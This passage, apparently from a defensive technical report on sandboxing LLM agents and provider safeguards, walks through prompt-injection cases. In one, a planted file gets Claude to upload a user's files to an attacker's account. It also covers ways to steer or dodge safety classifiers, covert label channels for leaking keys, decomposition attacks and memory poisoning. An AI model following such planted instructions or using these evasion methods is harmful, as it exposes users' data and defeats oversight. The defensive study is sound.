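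Many people may run coding agents without a sandbox. Prasakis (2026), in *SideKernel*, surveyed 68 users of these agents and found that fewer than 40% use one. He recruited respondents through his own contacts and university groups and calls the result anecdotal. Programmers have to choose to use a sandbox, but a shop can impose one on every request.

Cowork, Anthropic's product for general office work, also runs on the user's computer, but its users are less likely to know how to judge a command. Anthropic therefore put it in a virtual machine with a fixed boundary. The virtual machine can access Claude's settings and a folder the user selects, while credentials stay in the host's password store. The user's folder can be read-only, fully writable, or writable without permission to delete. Before allowing access to a file, the system has to follow any shortcuts, since a shortcut inside the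 folder can point to a file outside it.

At first the agent loop, the program that calls the model and carries out its tool requests, ran inside the virtual machine too. If the machine failed to start, Cowork couldn't respond. Anthropic moved the loop outside so that Claude could still talk to the user and help fix the problem, but the code Claude runs stayed in the virtual machine. Local connectors also moved out, because they were hard to audit inside the machine, broke when the machine was updated, and sometimes needed programs on the host.

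Managed Agents, Anthropic's service that runs agents for other developers, also separates the loop from the code, and Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* gives further reasons for doing so. When the two shared a container, the model couldn't begin until the container had started, credentials were kept alongside the code, and a crash ended the whole task.

Anthropic says that moving Cowork's loop from the virtual machine to the host had little effect on security, because the virtual machine still controls the code's access to files and the network. But Anthropic also says the original design had the advantage that no process outside the machine could grant an exception. Running the loop on the host at least makes such a process possible, and security now also depends on administrators choosing the connectors outside the machine carefully. For a support assistant, running the loop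 on the host and the code in a virtual machine makes sense as long as the loop can call only a few narrow tools.

### Where the designs failed

Some of the failures happened before the sandbox could take effect. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outsiders reported three flaws in Claude Code that let code run before the user had agreed to anything. In the simplest case, Claude Code read a project's settings at startup, before asking whether the user trusted the folder. Those settings could include a command to run automatically, so a programmer who opened a stranger's project to review it might run the stranger's command before answering. Claude Code now waits for the user's answer before reading the settings.

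In a phishing exercise that didn't rely on any software flaw, Claude Code sent out an employee's cloud credentials in 24 of 25 trials. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the environment would have helped, either by blocking the outgoing message or by keeping the credentials out of reach. By default, Claude Code's sandbox is better at blocking outgoing messages than at keeping credentials out of reach, because commands can read most of the computer unless the user denies access to particular folders.

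Cowork has to contact Anthropic's servers, so their address was on the allowlist. An outside researcher showed that this let an attacker steal data. A hostile file in the user's folder contained instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account, and Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's other files to that account. The proxy allowed the upload because it checked only the destination. Anthropic added a second proxy that accepts only requests carrying the session's own credential, so the attacker's key no longer works.

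The virtual machine also hid what Cowork was doing from the security software that companies use to detect suspicious activity on employees' computers, because all of Cowork appears on the host as a single process. Anthropic lets administrators collect logs afterwards, but concedes that these don't replace live monitoring. A company that isolates code more strongly may therefore need to build some of its own monitoring outside the sandbox.

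Anthropic reports that widely used components, such as gVisor and the hypervisors, held up in all three products, and that the parts that failed were ones it had written itself. Its account covers only the failures it knows about, but is unusually detailed. Willison welcomed it because he often finds sandbox products too poorly documented to know how far to trust them. A small company has even more reason to use standard components, since it probably has nobody to test its own sandbox.

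### Sandlock and CELLMATE

Anthropic's designs mostly restrict files and destinations. Two research systems set finer limits: Sandlock for commands on Linux and CELLMATE for agents that use a web browser.

Sandlock sets some rules before a program starts and makes other decisions while it runs. It uses Landlock and seccomp to set the fixed rules, such as which folders the program may read, and the kernel enforces them. A supervisor outside the sandbox makes the decisions that depend on what the program does, such as which address it tries to contact. The program could give a permitted address and change it after the check, so the supervisor copies the address, checks the copy and makes the connection itself. The supervisor refuses any action it can't check safely.

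Sandlock can also separate work into two stages, one that reads outside text and one that has network access, with a one-way channel from the first to the second. In the shop, the first stage could read the carpenter's PDF and pass the price to the second, which can contact the payment service but can't open the PDF. The kernel enforces the separation that dual-model designs require. It doesn't check what passes through the channel, so the shop would still need code to reject anything except a price.

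Wang and Zheng ran ten checks on Sandlock, including reading a forbidden file, contacting an unlisted address, and using too much memory. Sandlock allowed or blocked each action as its policy required. The checks show that the rules work in ordinary conditions, but none was a serious attempt to escape. Sandlock also doesn't defend against flaws in the kernel, and its limits on memory and processes are better suited to containing buggy programs than hostile ones.

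*CELLMATE* addresses a problem specific to browser agents, which click and type in a browser where the user is already logged in. A rule about clicks is of little use, because clicking the same spot on the screen might open an email on one page and delete it on another. When Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025) stopped an agent from going directly to a website, it got there through a search engine.

Their system instead checks the requests that the browser sends to websites. Each website would publish a list of the actions its requests perform, such as viewing a basket or placing an order, along with policies for those actions. A policy might permit orders of up to $50. A counter can limit the number of orders, so that an agent can't get around the rule by placing two orders for $49 each. A language model chooses the policies from the user's instructions before the agent reads any web page, and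 the user confirms them.

Three models each chose policies for 209 tasks on shopping, travel and software sites, and picked exactly the right ones more than 94% of the time in every category. They did less well when they also had to fill in details such as a spending limit, getting everything right between 81% and 97% of the time on 32 shopping tasks.

Meng and colleagues tested enforcement with scripts that carried out 12 attacks directly on GitLab, as a completely hijacked agent would. They used scripts instead of trying to persuade an agent to misbehave because the attacks in the existing benchmark succeeded less than 17% of the time. CELLMATE blocked all 12 attacks, each of which required an action that the policy prohibited. If the policy had allowed comments, an attacker could still have posted a harmful one. The checks made a series of page visits take 7.25% to 15% longer, depending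 on how many actions the website listed.

CELLMATE can express rules closer to a shop's concerns, such as a maximum price, but someone has to describe every relevant action on every site. The researchers wrote the GitLab list by hand. Sandlock can restrict requests by address and type without help from websites, but it can't identify which request pays for a wardrobe.

Neither system would be enough for the shop's refunds. CELLMATE trusts the user's instructions when it chooses a policy, so a dishonest customer could ask for a task that requires more authority. The shop should write its refund policy itself and apply it to everyone.

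### A sandbox for the calculation tool

The shop may not need to run Python. If customers only ask about prices and discounts, the tool could be a calculator that accepts numbers, brackets and the four basic operations, with a limit on the length of the input. The calculator has no function for opening a file, so nobody has to filter programs for attempts to open one. Suspicious requests should go to the calculator if it can answer them.

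Some questions do need a program, such as how to fit a set of cabinets along a wall with the fewest gaps. For those, the shop could start with these settings. The numbers are only illustrative, and the shop could adjust them after testing ordinary requests.

| Control | Setting |
|---|---|
| Isolation | A new gVisor container or Firecracker virtual machine for each calculation |
| Files | Python, its standard library, and one read-only file containing the measurements or prices needed |
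| Network | None, not even a proxy |
| Credentials | None |
| Permissions | An ordinary user, with no way to gain further privileges |
| Limits | 5 seconds, one processor, 256 MB of memory, 10 processes and 10 MB of temporary files |
| Output | At most 20 numbers, in a format that code outside the sandbox checks |
| After use | Destroy the sandbox, but keep the program and its result in a log outside |

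The shop's own code should create the input file. If the model chose what went into it, hostile text might get the model to include another customer's details. If the file contains only this customer's measurements or prices, a hijacked program has almost nothing to steal. Because the program has no network connection, the shop also doesn't have to judge whether an approved website offers a way to upload data.

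gVisor would probably be fast enough, since calculations rarely open many files once Python has loaded. Either kind of isolation is cheap enough to use for every request, including those that the classifier considers harmless. The shop has to do this anyway, because the attacks its classifier misses go to the full handler, where the same tool runs the same kind of code.

Time limits don't stop someone from submitting one slow program after another. If the shop also limits each conversation to ten calculations, a hostile customer can use at most 50 seconds of processor time per conversation. The shop can also limit how many conversations each sender opens.

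A hijacked program can still give the wrong answer. It might report that returning a £90 table earns a refund of £600, and the model could repeat this to the customer. The refund tool should therefore ignore the program's figure and work out the amount from the shop's records.

Before launch, developers should test the sandbox with programs that try to open other files, contact a website, fill the memory, start hundreds of processes or run forever. They should repeat these tests whenever the settings change. Another test should prevent the sandbox from starting, to check that the tool returns an error instead of running the program somewhere else. After such an error, the assistant can ask an employee to answer the question.

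## What does handing a flagged request to a weaker model achieve, and should the sender be told?

A container can keep a hijacked program away from the shop's passwords, but it can't make a dangerous answer safe. If someone asks a general-purpose assistant to turn a newly discovered software flaw into a working attack, the reply is harmful wherever the assistant runs, because the sender can copy it out of any chat window. Refusing everyone would also turn away engineers who need the same answer to fix their own software. OpenAI and Anthropic have both tried a compromise in which a classifier flags the request and a fallback model, less capable than the one the sender chose, answers it.

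### OpenAI's rerouting and its successors

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026. It was the first model the company treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability, meaning the ability to remove bottlenecks that keep attackers from working at scale. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was this capable but couldn't rule it out.

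OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes classifiers that looked for signs of suspicious activity and sent high-risk traffic to an older model, GPT-5.2. OpenAI expected this to affect a very small portion of traffic but gave no figure. Many of the checks applied to whole accounts, so a programmer could lose the newer model for unrelated work until she verified her identity. OpenAI said that in most cases it planned to judge individual requests instead.

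Some users found out about the switch before OpenAI told them. On 12 February, a subscriber reported in *Ask HN* (2026), a post on the forum Hacker News, that GPT-5.3-Codex had become slower that afternoon and felt different. The subscriber turned on logging and saw that GPT-5.2 had answered. OpenAI first added a notice to a test version of its command-line program and promised to add it to its other products within days.

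OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 in June as a series of three models: Sol, the strongest, then Terra and Luna. Instead of handing a flagged request to a weaker model, the company made the sender wait. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* explains that classifiers check a reply while the model is writing it. In higher-risk cases, the model can pause while a larger reasoning model reads the conversation and decides whether to release the reply. An honest sender who passes this check loses some time but still gets an answer from the model she chose.

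She could also stop waiting and retry with Luna, which didn't use the extra check. OpenAI said this option would never switch models without telling her. An account with many recent risky requests could face temporary checks on everything it sent to Sol or Terra, including requests that had nothing to do with security or biology.

By the end of July, OpenAI had removed the Luna option and the account-level checks from its help page *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, but it may have kept them in its products. The February arrangement has lapsed for at least some users, because both models involved are no longer available in Codex through ChatGPT subscriptions, according to the forum thread *GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex have been sunset in Codex with ChatGPT subscriptions*.

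OpenAI changes how GPT-6 Astra, released in September, behaves for accounts that the company considers higher risk. The model refuses a broader range of cybersecurity requests from them, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, as of November 2026, sets rules for the API, the service through which developers use the models in their own products. If a customer is flagged while using a model that OpenAI classifies as High or Critical for cybersecurity, they get an error or temporarily lose access to that model. Neither document mentions an automatic switch to a weaker model, though Codex has separate safeguards.

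### Anthropic's fallback system

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a public version of its Mythos 5 model, on 9 June 2026. Mythos models are so good at hacking that Anthropic had previously given them only to selected partners. Classifiers check every request to Fable 5. If they flag one, Anthropic's own apps run it again on an Opus model, show a notice and label the reply with that model's name.

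The table combines the rules in Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* and *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, as they stood in October 2026.

| Flagged subject | Fable 5 and 5.1 | Opus 5 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 answers | Opus 4.8 answers | Opus 4.8 answers |
| Biology that could help or harm, such as virology | Opus 5 answers | No fallback | Opus 5 answers |
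| Some work on building leading language models | An Opus model answers | No fallback | Opus 5 answers |
| Distillation, or extracting the model's reasoning to copy it | An Opus model may answer | Blocked | Blocked |

Opus 5 has no fallback for biology because Anthropic considers it less capable than Fable 5 at long research projects. Its safeguards are similar to those of Opus 4.8. When Opus 5.5 improved on Opus 5 in biology, Anthropic gave it classifiers like Fable's. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes an even newer model that also hands cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 and biology requests to Opus 5.

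After a switch, the conversation stays on the Opus model until the user changes it back, which may trigger another switch because the flagged text is still in the conversation. Users can turn off automatic switching. A flagged request then pauses the conversation, and the user can edit her message.

Developers who use the API get a refusal unless they ask for a fallback, and they have to ask in every call (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026, *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*). A feature such as a retry button often builds its own request and can leave out the fallback setting. If an application runs several agents at once, only the agent whose request was refused moves to the fallback model.

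A classifier can also interrupt a reply partway through. With fallback turned on, the API keeps the text that Fable 5 has sent, marks the point of the switch, and has Opus 4.8 continue from there. An honest user therefore doesn't lose the partial answer, but the switch can't take back anything dangerous that a hostile user has already received.

Anthropic's early data, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, showed no fallback in more than 95% of Fable sessions. A session can contain many requests, so the share of requests that triggered a fallback was presumably lower than 5%. The figure doesn't show how many fallbacks were mistakes, but some clearly were. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that asking Fable 5 "What is protein?" triggered a fallback, though the same question worked normally soon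 afterwards.

Anthropic has since made the classifiers stricter in some ways and looser in others. It suspended access to Fable 5 on 12 June and restored it around the start of July with a new classifier. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that, in more than 99% of cases, this classifier blocks the jailbreak that had prompted US export controls. The figure covers one known technique, so it is weak evidence of how the classifier would handle a new one.

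*Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic loosened the biology classifier in August, which cut the number of blocks by about 85%. Since hostile requests are rare, most of the removed blocks were probably false positives. Judging whether the change did harm would also require knowing how many dangerous requests now get through. The restrictions remain heavy for specialists, and in October Anthropic was still advising professional biologists not to rely on Fable 5 or 5.1 for research.

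### How much does the weaker model withhold?

Handing a flagged request to a weaker model withholds only what the stronger model can do and the weaker one can't. If Opus 4.8 can already write the attack someone wants, moving the request from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 doesn't protect anyone.

OpenAI's measurements suggest that an attacker it rerouted to a weaker model in February may not have lost much capability. On CVE-Bench, which tests whether a model can find and exploit real flaws in web applications, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% and GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87%. The two models tied on a set of professional hacking puzzles. The real gap may have been wider, though, because the actual fallback was GPT-5.2, not GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI also warned that these tests miss much of what makes an attack succeed against a defended target, and GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass OpenAI's thresholds on all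 three of the company's cybersecurity tests.

Independent tests of Fable 5 offer another way to estimate the gap. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, describes how the testing company Vals AI scored Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The score was 93.18% when Opus 4.8, the fallback model, answered the questions that Fable 5 refused, and 55.56% when refusals counted as wrong answers. An honest science student therefore loses very little when she gets the fallback model, and far more when she gets a refusal. But the fallback model also gives a malicious student nearly as much help as Fable 5 would, at least on exam questions.

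The gap seems larger on long tasks, such as those in Agents' Last Exam, where Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed without a switch, compared with 15.8% for Opus 4.8. None of this work was an attack, though, so it doesn't show how much further an attacker would get with Fable 5 than with Opus 4.8, which is what matters for security.

The fallback model also has to be weak enough to make the switch worthwhile. Without its safeguards, Opus 5.5 scored 67.6% on one of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, compared with 61.7% for Mythos 5.1. Switching to an unrestricted Opus 5.5 would have taken little away from an attacker, and Anthropic still uses the older Opus 4.8 as the fallback. If Anthropic keeps improving its main models and never updates the fallback, a security engineer whose request is flagged will lose more capability with each release. This is an inference from the current arrangement,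 and Anthropic has not announced it.

The capability gap matters little for the furniture shop, because issuing a refund takes no expertise. It matters more whether the fallback model keeps the refund tool, and under Anthropic's launch-day rules for developers, it does. Bricken and colleagues list what a developer can change for the fallback model in an automatic retry: the maximum reply length, the thinking and output settings, and the speed. The list doesn't include tools. A developer can send the retry herself with fewer tools, but she then loses a billing credit that requires the same instructions, messages and tools as the blocked request. With the credit, she pays 10% of the normal input price for text that Anthropic had already stored for the first model. A shop that removed the refund tool would pay at least ten times as much for that text, though the sum is still likely to be small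 for a short conversation about a wardrobe.

### Could planted text force the switch?

Anthropic's classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, web search results and stored memory. Anthropic warns that content the user didn't type can therefore trigger a block. If the carpenter's PDF contained a hidden passage about building malware, an innocent customer's whole conversation might move to Opus 4.8.

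An attacker might trigger the fallback on purpose by hiding two passages in the PDF, one to set off the cybersecurity classifier and one containing an instruction to refund the whole order. If the fallback model is easier to fool, the first passage makes the second more likely to work. This risk is an inference from how the system works, and Anthropic hasn't reported a case.

The evidence that fallback models are easier to fool is indirect. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra resists prompt injection significantly better than GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had previewed only about two months earlier. Since companies choose older models as fallbacks, this suggests that switching to one could weaken the defence against injection. But the overview gives no figures, and Sol isn't Astra's fallback. Single attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 almost never succeeded in the Gray Swan benchmark, so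 a planted command has little chance of working on the first attempt against its replacement, Opus 4.8, unless the newer model is worse. A company could settle the question by giving its main model and its fallback the same tools and hostile documents.

Other attacks don't depend on how well the fallback model resists. For example, if the shop uses the API without configuring a fallback, a planted passage about malware triggers a refusal, and the customer's claim isn't processed. The shop's code should catch these refusals and pass the claims to an employee.

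OpenAI's API rules create a similar problem for shops that use a model it classifies as High or Critical. A stranger could keep asking the support chat about hacking until the shop's traffic passed OpenAI's threshold. If the shop sends all its customers' requests under a single identity, it could lose access altogether. OpenAI lets developers attach a separate identifier to each user so that it can cut off only the user responsible. It also uses human review and warnings when deciding whether to cut off access.

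The dual-model design also limits what a forced downgrade can affect. Only the quarantined model reads the PDF, so only that model would be switched, and the privileged model that requests refunds would stay the same. If the shop uses a single model, its code can withdraw the refund tool for the rest of the conversation after any switch.

### The hidden limits in Fable 5

When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it also limited some replies without telling the sender. The dispute that followed was partly about which requests this affected.

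Anthropic's own documents show that the hidden limits applied to work on building advanced language models. The system card passage that Willison (2026) quotes in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* describes limits on "requests targeting frontier LLM development", such as designing chips for AI or setting up the infrastructure to train a large model. The launch-day guide by Bricken and colleagues lists attempts to extract the model's reasoning among the requests that return an open refusal. These documents contradict WinBuzzer (2026), which reported that the change Anthropic later made concerned suspected distillation (using a large model's outputs to train another model).

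Under these limits, Fable 5 still replied, but Anthropic made it less effective. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, and that the system card described the intervention as "not visible to the user". By contrast, users already received a notice when their requests about biology or hacking were flagged.

Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, accepted that Anthropic was entitled to run sensitive filters if it told users about them, but called the hidden limits appalling. Other critics worried that researchers could no longer test the model fairly or use it for work in the public interest. Anthropic gave way within about two days of the launch. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's statement that it was making the "safeguards for frontier LLM development"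 visible and had "made the wrong tradeoff". Flagged requests would now go openly to Opus 4.8.

This didn't satisfy critics who objected to the restriction itself, which a notice doesn't address. Willison wanted Anthropic to drop the category. In a post quoted by Fortune (2026), Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, suggested that the company with the best model should stop using it to develop frontier AI and let everyone else have it.

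### Should the sender be told?

Secrecy does have a security benefit. An attacker who is notified knows that his last attempt failed, so he can change the wording and try again. The automated attacks by Nasr and colleagues relied on more detailed feedback of this kind. An attacker who gets a mediocre answer with no explanation can't easily tell whether the classifier flagged his request or the model just isn't very good.

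But an attacker can find out that the model has changed. The subscriber on Hacker News wasn't looking for a change at first, but noticed one from the model's speed and feel. An attacker can also test for it by including a hard problem that only the stronger model solves, or by asking the same question with and without the suspicious detail and comparing the answers. An honest user has no reason to run such tests. If a hidden limit makes her code slower or her experiment fail, she'll probably blame her own idea. Secrecy is therefore likely to mislead her for longer than it misleads a determined attacker, though nobody seems to have measured this.

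Anthropic defended the hidden limits by saying that they kept it from helping the people most willing to break its terms. That is a reason to limit the requests, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic had to hide the limits when it was already telling people about blocks on biological weapons and hacking.

A rate of 0.03% is also less reassuring when the limit is hidden. About 300 requests in a million are affected, but no sender can rule out that theirs was one of them. If affected senders are notified, everyone else knows they got the model they asked for.

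Benchmarks show why it matters that the sender knows which model answered. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, found that Opus 4.8 took over from Fable 5 on about 8% of the tasks in its main index, and published a single score that combined both models' results. Vals AI published one set of scores with the fallback and another that counted refusals as failures. Counting refusals as failures lowered Fable 5's overall index score only slightly, from 75.14% to 74.92%, but moved it from second place to 94th on GPQA Diamond. Agents' Last Exam separated the tasks that Fable 5 had done alone from those where Opus 4.8 had helped.

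The testers could do this only because Anthropic recorded each switch, and even then they had to search a separate Claude Code log to find the record. If the limits had been hidden, they would have unknowingly published scores that mixed two levels of performance. An outside auditor checking whether a company restricts some groups of customers more than others would face the same difficulty.

A provider can make probing harder without hiding the result. Anthropic now charges for some requests that its classifiers block before any reply appears, to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. An attacker who tries thousands of variations pays for each one. Honest users flagged by mistake also pay, which may be why Anthropic charges only in the categories where it says false positives are rarest: biology, distillation and language-model development.

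A shop that builds on one of these services has to tell its customers itself when the fallback model has answered. According to Bricken and colleagues, if the classifier blocks a request before any text appears, a streamed reply begins with the fallback model's answer and contains no marker. Later replies in the same conversation have no marker either, so the shop's code has to check the usage record to see which model answered.

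She needs to know what she isn't getting and what to do about it. She doesn't need the classifier's score or the phrase that set it off, which would help an attacker more than her. The shop's assistant could tell her that it can't issue refunds in this chat and that an employee will review her claim by Thursday. It shouldn't accuse her of anything, since most flags are wrong. OpenAI similarly explains in its notice that an extra check doesn't by itself mean the user broke its rules.

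### Decoy replies

An application could go further than hiding a limit and give suspected attackers something false, such as an exploit that doesn't work, an invented list of buyers, or confirmation of a refund that never happened. Security teams use honeypots, which are fake computers that waste intruders' time and reveal their methods. A decoy reply might do the same to an automated attack that rewords a prompt until one version appears to succeed, and the attack may stop if the fake is convincing.

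At the error rates in the shop's example, about eleven honest customers would get a false answer as a decoy for every attacker who did. A customer with a false refund confirmation is worse off than one who was refused, because she stops pursuing her claim and may have missed the deadline for returning the wardrobe by the time she checks her bank statement.

The earlier cost comparison shows how sure the shop would have to be. Suppose that refusing an honest customer costs 10 units, as before, and lying to her costs 50. Suppose also that a decoy wastes enough of an attacker's time to be worth 5 units to the shop. If $p$ is the chance that the request is hostile, a decoy is better than a refusal only when

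$$50(1-p) - 5p < 10(1-p),$$

or when $p$ is above about 89%. If the decoy wastes no time at all, refusal is always better. These numbers are as invented as the earlier ones, but a classifier whose flags are right 8% of the time is nowhere near that threshold.

Decoys may also fail against the people they target. An attacker can run a fake exploit and see that it doesn't work, much as malware can check whether it's inside a test machine. On dangerous subjects, a decoy realistic enough to fool an expert may have to contain some correct and harmful detail.

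The shop can use a decoy more safely where no legitimate request would reach it. For example, it could add a few invented customers to its database, with email addresses it controls. A customer asking about her own wardrobe would never see them. If someone wrote to one of those addresses, the shop would know its list had leaked.

### Verified access

Telling a security engineer that a weaker model handled her request still leaves her without the help she needs. OpenAI and Anthropic address this by checking who she is, because they often can't tell from her request what she intends. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request to find vulnerabilities in "my code", which could come from someone who wants to fix them or someone who wants to exploit them.

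When OpenAI began rerouting traffic in February, individuals could verify their identity on a website and companies could apply for their whole team. In August, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) announced two levels of access, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Individuals must meet account-security requirements that cover identity verification and hardware security keys, small devices that make an account harder to steal. Approval for Blue covers a particular person or service, project and model, and Red requires a separate approval.

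Anthropic has separate programmes for cybersecurity and life sciences, and neither immediately covers every model. In October, Anthropic said Opus 5.5 wasn't available through the cybersecurity programme, but by November it had added the model.

Verification doesn't always prevent interruptions. One user in the Hacker News thread complains that the rerouting came back even after they had verified. In *Codex becoming unusable for biology and bioinf research?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a researcher says that verified access seems to be restricted to the United States or difficult for individuals to get. These two complaints don't show how common such problems are. But people without an employer to vouch for them, or in countries the programme serves poorly, are likely to find verification harder, even if their work is legitimate.

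Verifying a person's identity also doesn't show that the files she opens are safe. A verified engineer might ask an agent to study a suspicious program that contains planted instructions to attack someone else's server. Because she is verified, her agent has fewer restrictions than an ordinary user's would, even if it follows the planted instructions instead of hers. This is Hardy's confused deputy again, with the engineer's verified status in place of the compiler's access to the billing file. OpenAI tells developers that verified access doesn't configure their tools. It advises them to check each sensitive action against what they have authorised, to enforce separate limits on files and networks, and to stop if the check isn't available.

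A login and an order number are enough to show that the customer bought the wardrobe, so the shop doesn't need passports or security keys. Its limits on requests with outside files should still apply to her, however well it knows her.

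## What can a sandbox safely allow a model to do?

When a customer's request goes to the sandboxed handler because of the carpenter's PDF, the handler still has to do something useful for her. To decide what to permit, the shop can assume that an attacker completely controls the model and work out the worst he could do with each permission. The table ranks eight permissions from least to most dangerous.

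| Permission | Worst outcome | Acceptable if |
|---|---|---|
| Return one of a fixed set of labels | The label is wrong, or leaks a few bits of a secret | A wrong label does little harm, and the shop limits the number of calls |
| Return free text | The reply leaks everything the model can see, deceives the reader, or teaches someone to do harm | The handler holds no secrets, and the subject isn't dangerous |
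| Compute without a network | The program returns a false result, wastes processor time, or attacks its own sandbox | The sandbox is temporary and has strict limits, and other code checks the result |
| Read selected data | The model passes on every record it can read | The records belong to the person who gets the reply |
| Write to memory | A planted note controls later conversations | The full handler never reads the note |
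| Contact allowlisted services | The attacker uses everything those services offer | The shop's own code exposes only one narrow function of each |
| Message people or other agents | The attacker defrauds customers in the shop's name, or spreads his instructions | Code chooses the recipient and staff have written the text |
| Take irreversible actions | Money or data is gone for good | A check outside the model approves each action |

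The ranking is only a rule of thumb, because the risk of a permission also depends on what it is combined with. Reading data does no harm until the model can also pass on what it reads. Whether a label is harmless depends on what the application does with it. If the shop's code pays a refund whenever the model returns "approve", the model effectively has a refund tool.

### How much can a label leak?

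Suppose a hijacked model can see a secret 128-bit key and may only sort complaints into eight categories. The attacker can tell it to use the categories as a code, with "damaged" for 000, "late" for 001, and so on. A choice among $k$ labels carries at most $\log_2 k$ bits, so each reply carries 3 bits, and the whole key takes

$$\left\lceil \frac{128}{\log_2 8} \right\rceil = \lceil 42.7 \rceil = 43$$

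calls. The attacker has to see the label each time and specify which three bits he wants next. If the shop allows ten calls per conversation, he needs five conversations. An error message or a noticeable delay would work as an extra label, as with Lampson's covert channels.

The typed result in the dual-model design can carry more data. A six-digit order number can hold almost 20 bits, a choice among four categories 2 bits, and a repair cost between £0.00 and £999.99 almost 17 bits. An attacker could then extract the key in four calls. If the application checks that the order belongs to the logged-in customer, and that customer has four orders, the order number can hold only 2 bits and the attacker would need seven calls.

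Allowing the model to write free text puts no useful limit on how much it can leak. The key fits into 32 characters, and the model could hide it in the first letters of the words in a paragraph about wardrobes. A length limit doesn't help much, since any reply long enough to be useful has room for the key.

In FIDES, Costa and colleagues rank output types by how much information they can carry, from yes-or-no answers through choices from a fixed list to free text, so a policy can release a short answer drawn from private data but block a paragraph. But the amount of information is a poor guide to harm when the secret itself is small, because a single yes or no can reveal whether a particular neighbour bought a hospital bed.

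Keeping the secret out of the handler is safer, because the handler then can't leak it. The shop's calculation tool may return 20 numbers of 64 bits each, which is enough to carry ten keys, but that doesn't matter as long as the program can read only the customer's own measurements.

### When the answer is the danger

Keeping secrets out of the handler doesn't help if the attacker wants the model's own knowledge. The shop can prevent a harmful action by removing the tool it requires, but the model can give harmful information in a reply without using any tool.

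*Beyond Static Sandboxing* (Sidik and Rokach, 2026) reports this problem in AgentWarden, a system that restricts an agent's tools. A test prompt asked for a reverse shell, a program that gives an outsider control of a computer. A small model, qwen2.5:7b, wrote out the instructions without calling a tool, and AgentWarden let them through because it inspected only tool calls.

They then added a filter for the text of replies. In a test, it flagged all four dangerous replies and passed all three harmless ones, but seven examples are far too few to estimate its error rates. For dangerous subjects, the application has to limit the content of its answer by refusing, giving only general information or using a weaker model.

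All of these require the application to recognise the danger, and an attacker can hide it by splitting the task. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) describes an attacker who breaks a harmful task into harmless-looking questions, puts them to a strong, guarded model, and then uses a weak model on his own computer to combine the answers. For example, someone trying to get a remote job under a false identity might ask for a cover letter in one conversation and help with interview questions in another. Each request looks like it comes from an ordinary job seeker. The paper therefore argues for detecting misuse across conversations.

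That is much harder if the attacker also uses a new identity for each question. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) tested ten defences on 91 harmful tasks and 11,393 harmless requests for the same capabilities. A defence was allowed to deny at most 1% of those harmless requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. Every defence, including one with privileged information about exactly which operation each request involved, either failed to stop the attacks or exceeded these limits. On kinds of task the defences hadn't seen before, attacks succeeded at least 99% of the time on the first attempt and always by the second.

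A smarter classifier probably wouldn't solve this, because many honest people may ask for the same pieces. The paper suggests linking identities reliably, adding a cost for opening new accounts, or controlling how people use the answers.

A harmful action split into small requests is easier to stop than a harmful answer split the same way. A shop's daily cap on total refunds still applies if an attacker spreads small claims over many accounts, but nobody can stop him from combining answers he has copied to his own computer.

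### Reading and remembering

The sandboxed handler can safely read the customer's order if the shop's code selects the order before the model runs and only the customer will see the reply.

Some assistants have to handle one person's data while writing to another. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) describes a system that labels private records. Any destination other than the agent or the person the record is about counts as external. The system blocks an external message derived from a private record unless a separate model call classifies the message as unrelated to the record. That call receives only the records and the proposed message, and can output only "safe" or "blocked".

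The paper reports very low leakage, which it attributes to this narrow task and to the use of ordinary software to track the labels. But a model still makes the final decision, and it reads text that a hijacked model may have written. A shop whose customers ask only about their own orders can avoid this risk by never loading other customers' orders.

Writing to memory is more dangerous than reading because its effects outlast the conversation. Weeks later, the full handler may act on a planted note about pre-approved refunds, in a conversation that contains nothing suspicious.

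Few systems can repair this. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agent memory, found that only 27 of 435 works offered any way to roll back a bad record or its effects. *ChronoMem* (2026) describes a system that saves a version of the entire memory at every write and can restore an earlier one, though this also removes any good notes the agent has saved since. The system doesn't reverse effects outside the memory, so restoring an earlier version would remove the false note but would not recover the shop's refund. To find the affected refunds, the shop would need to have been recording which notes the model used for each one since before anything went wrong.

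The sandboxed handler should therefore keep notes only until the current conversation ends. If staff need a lasting record, it can add one to the customer's file, marked as an unverified claim and stored where the full handler can't read it.

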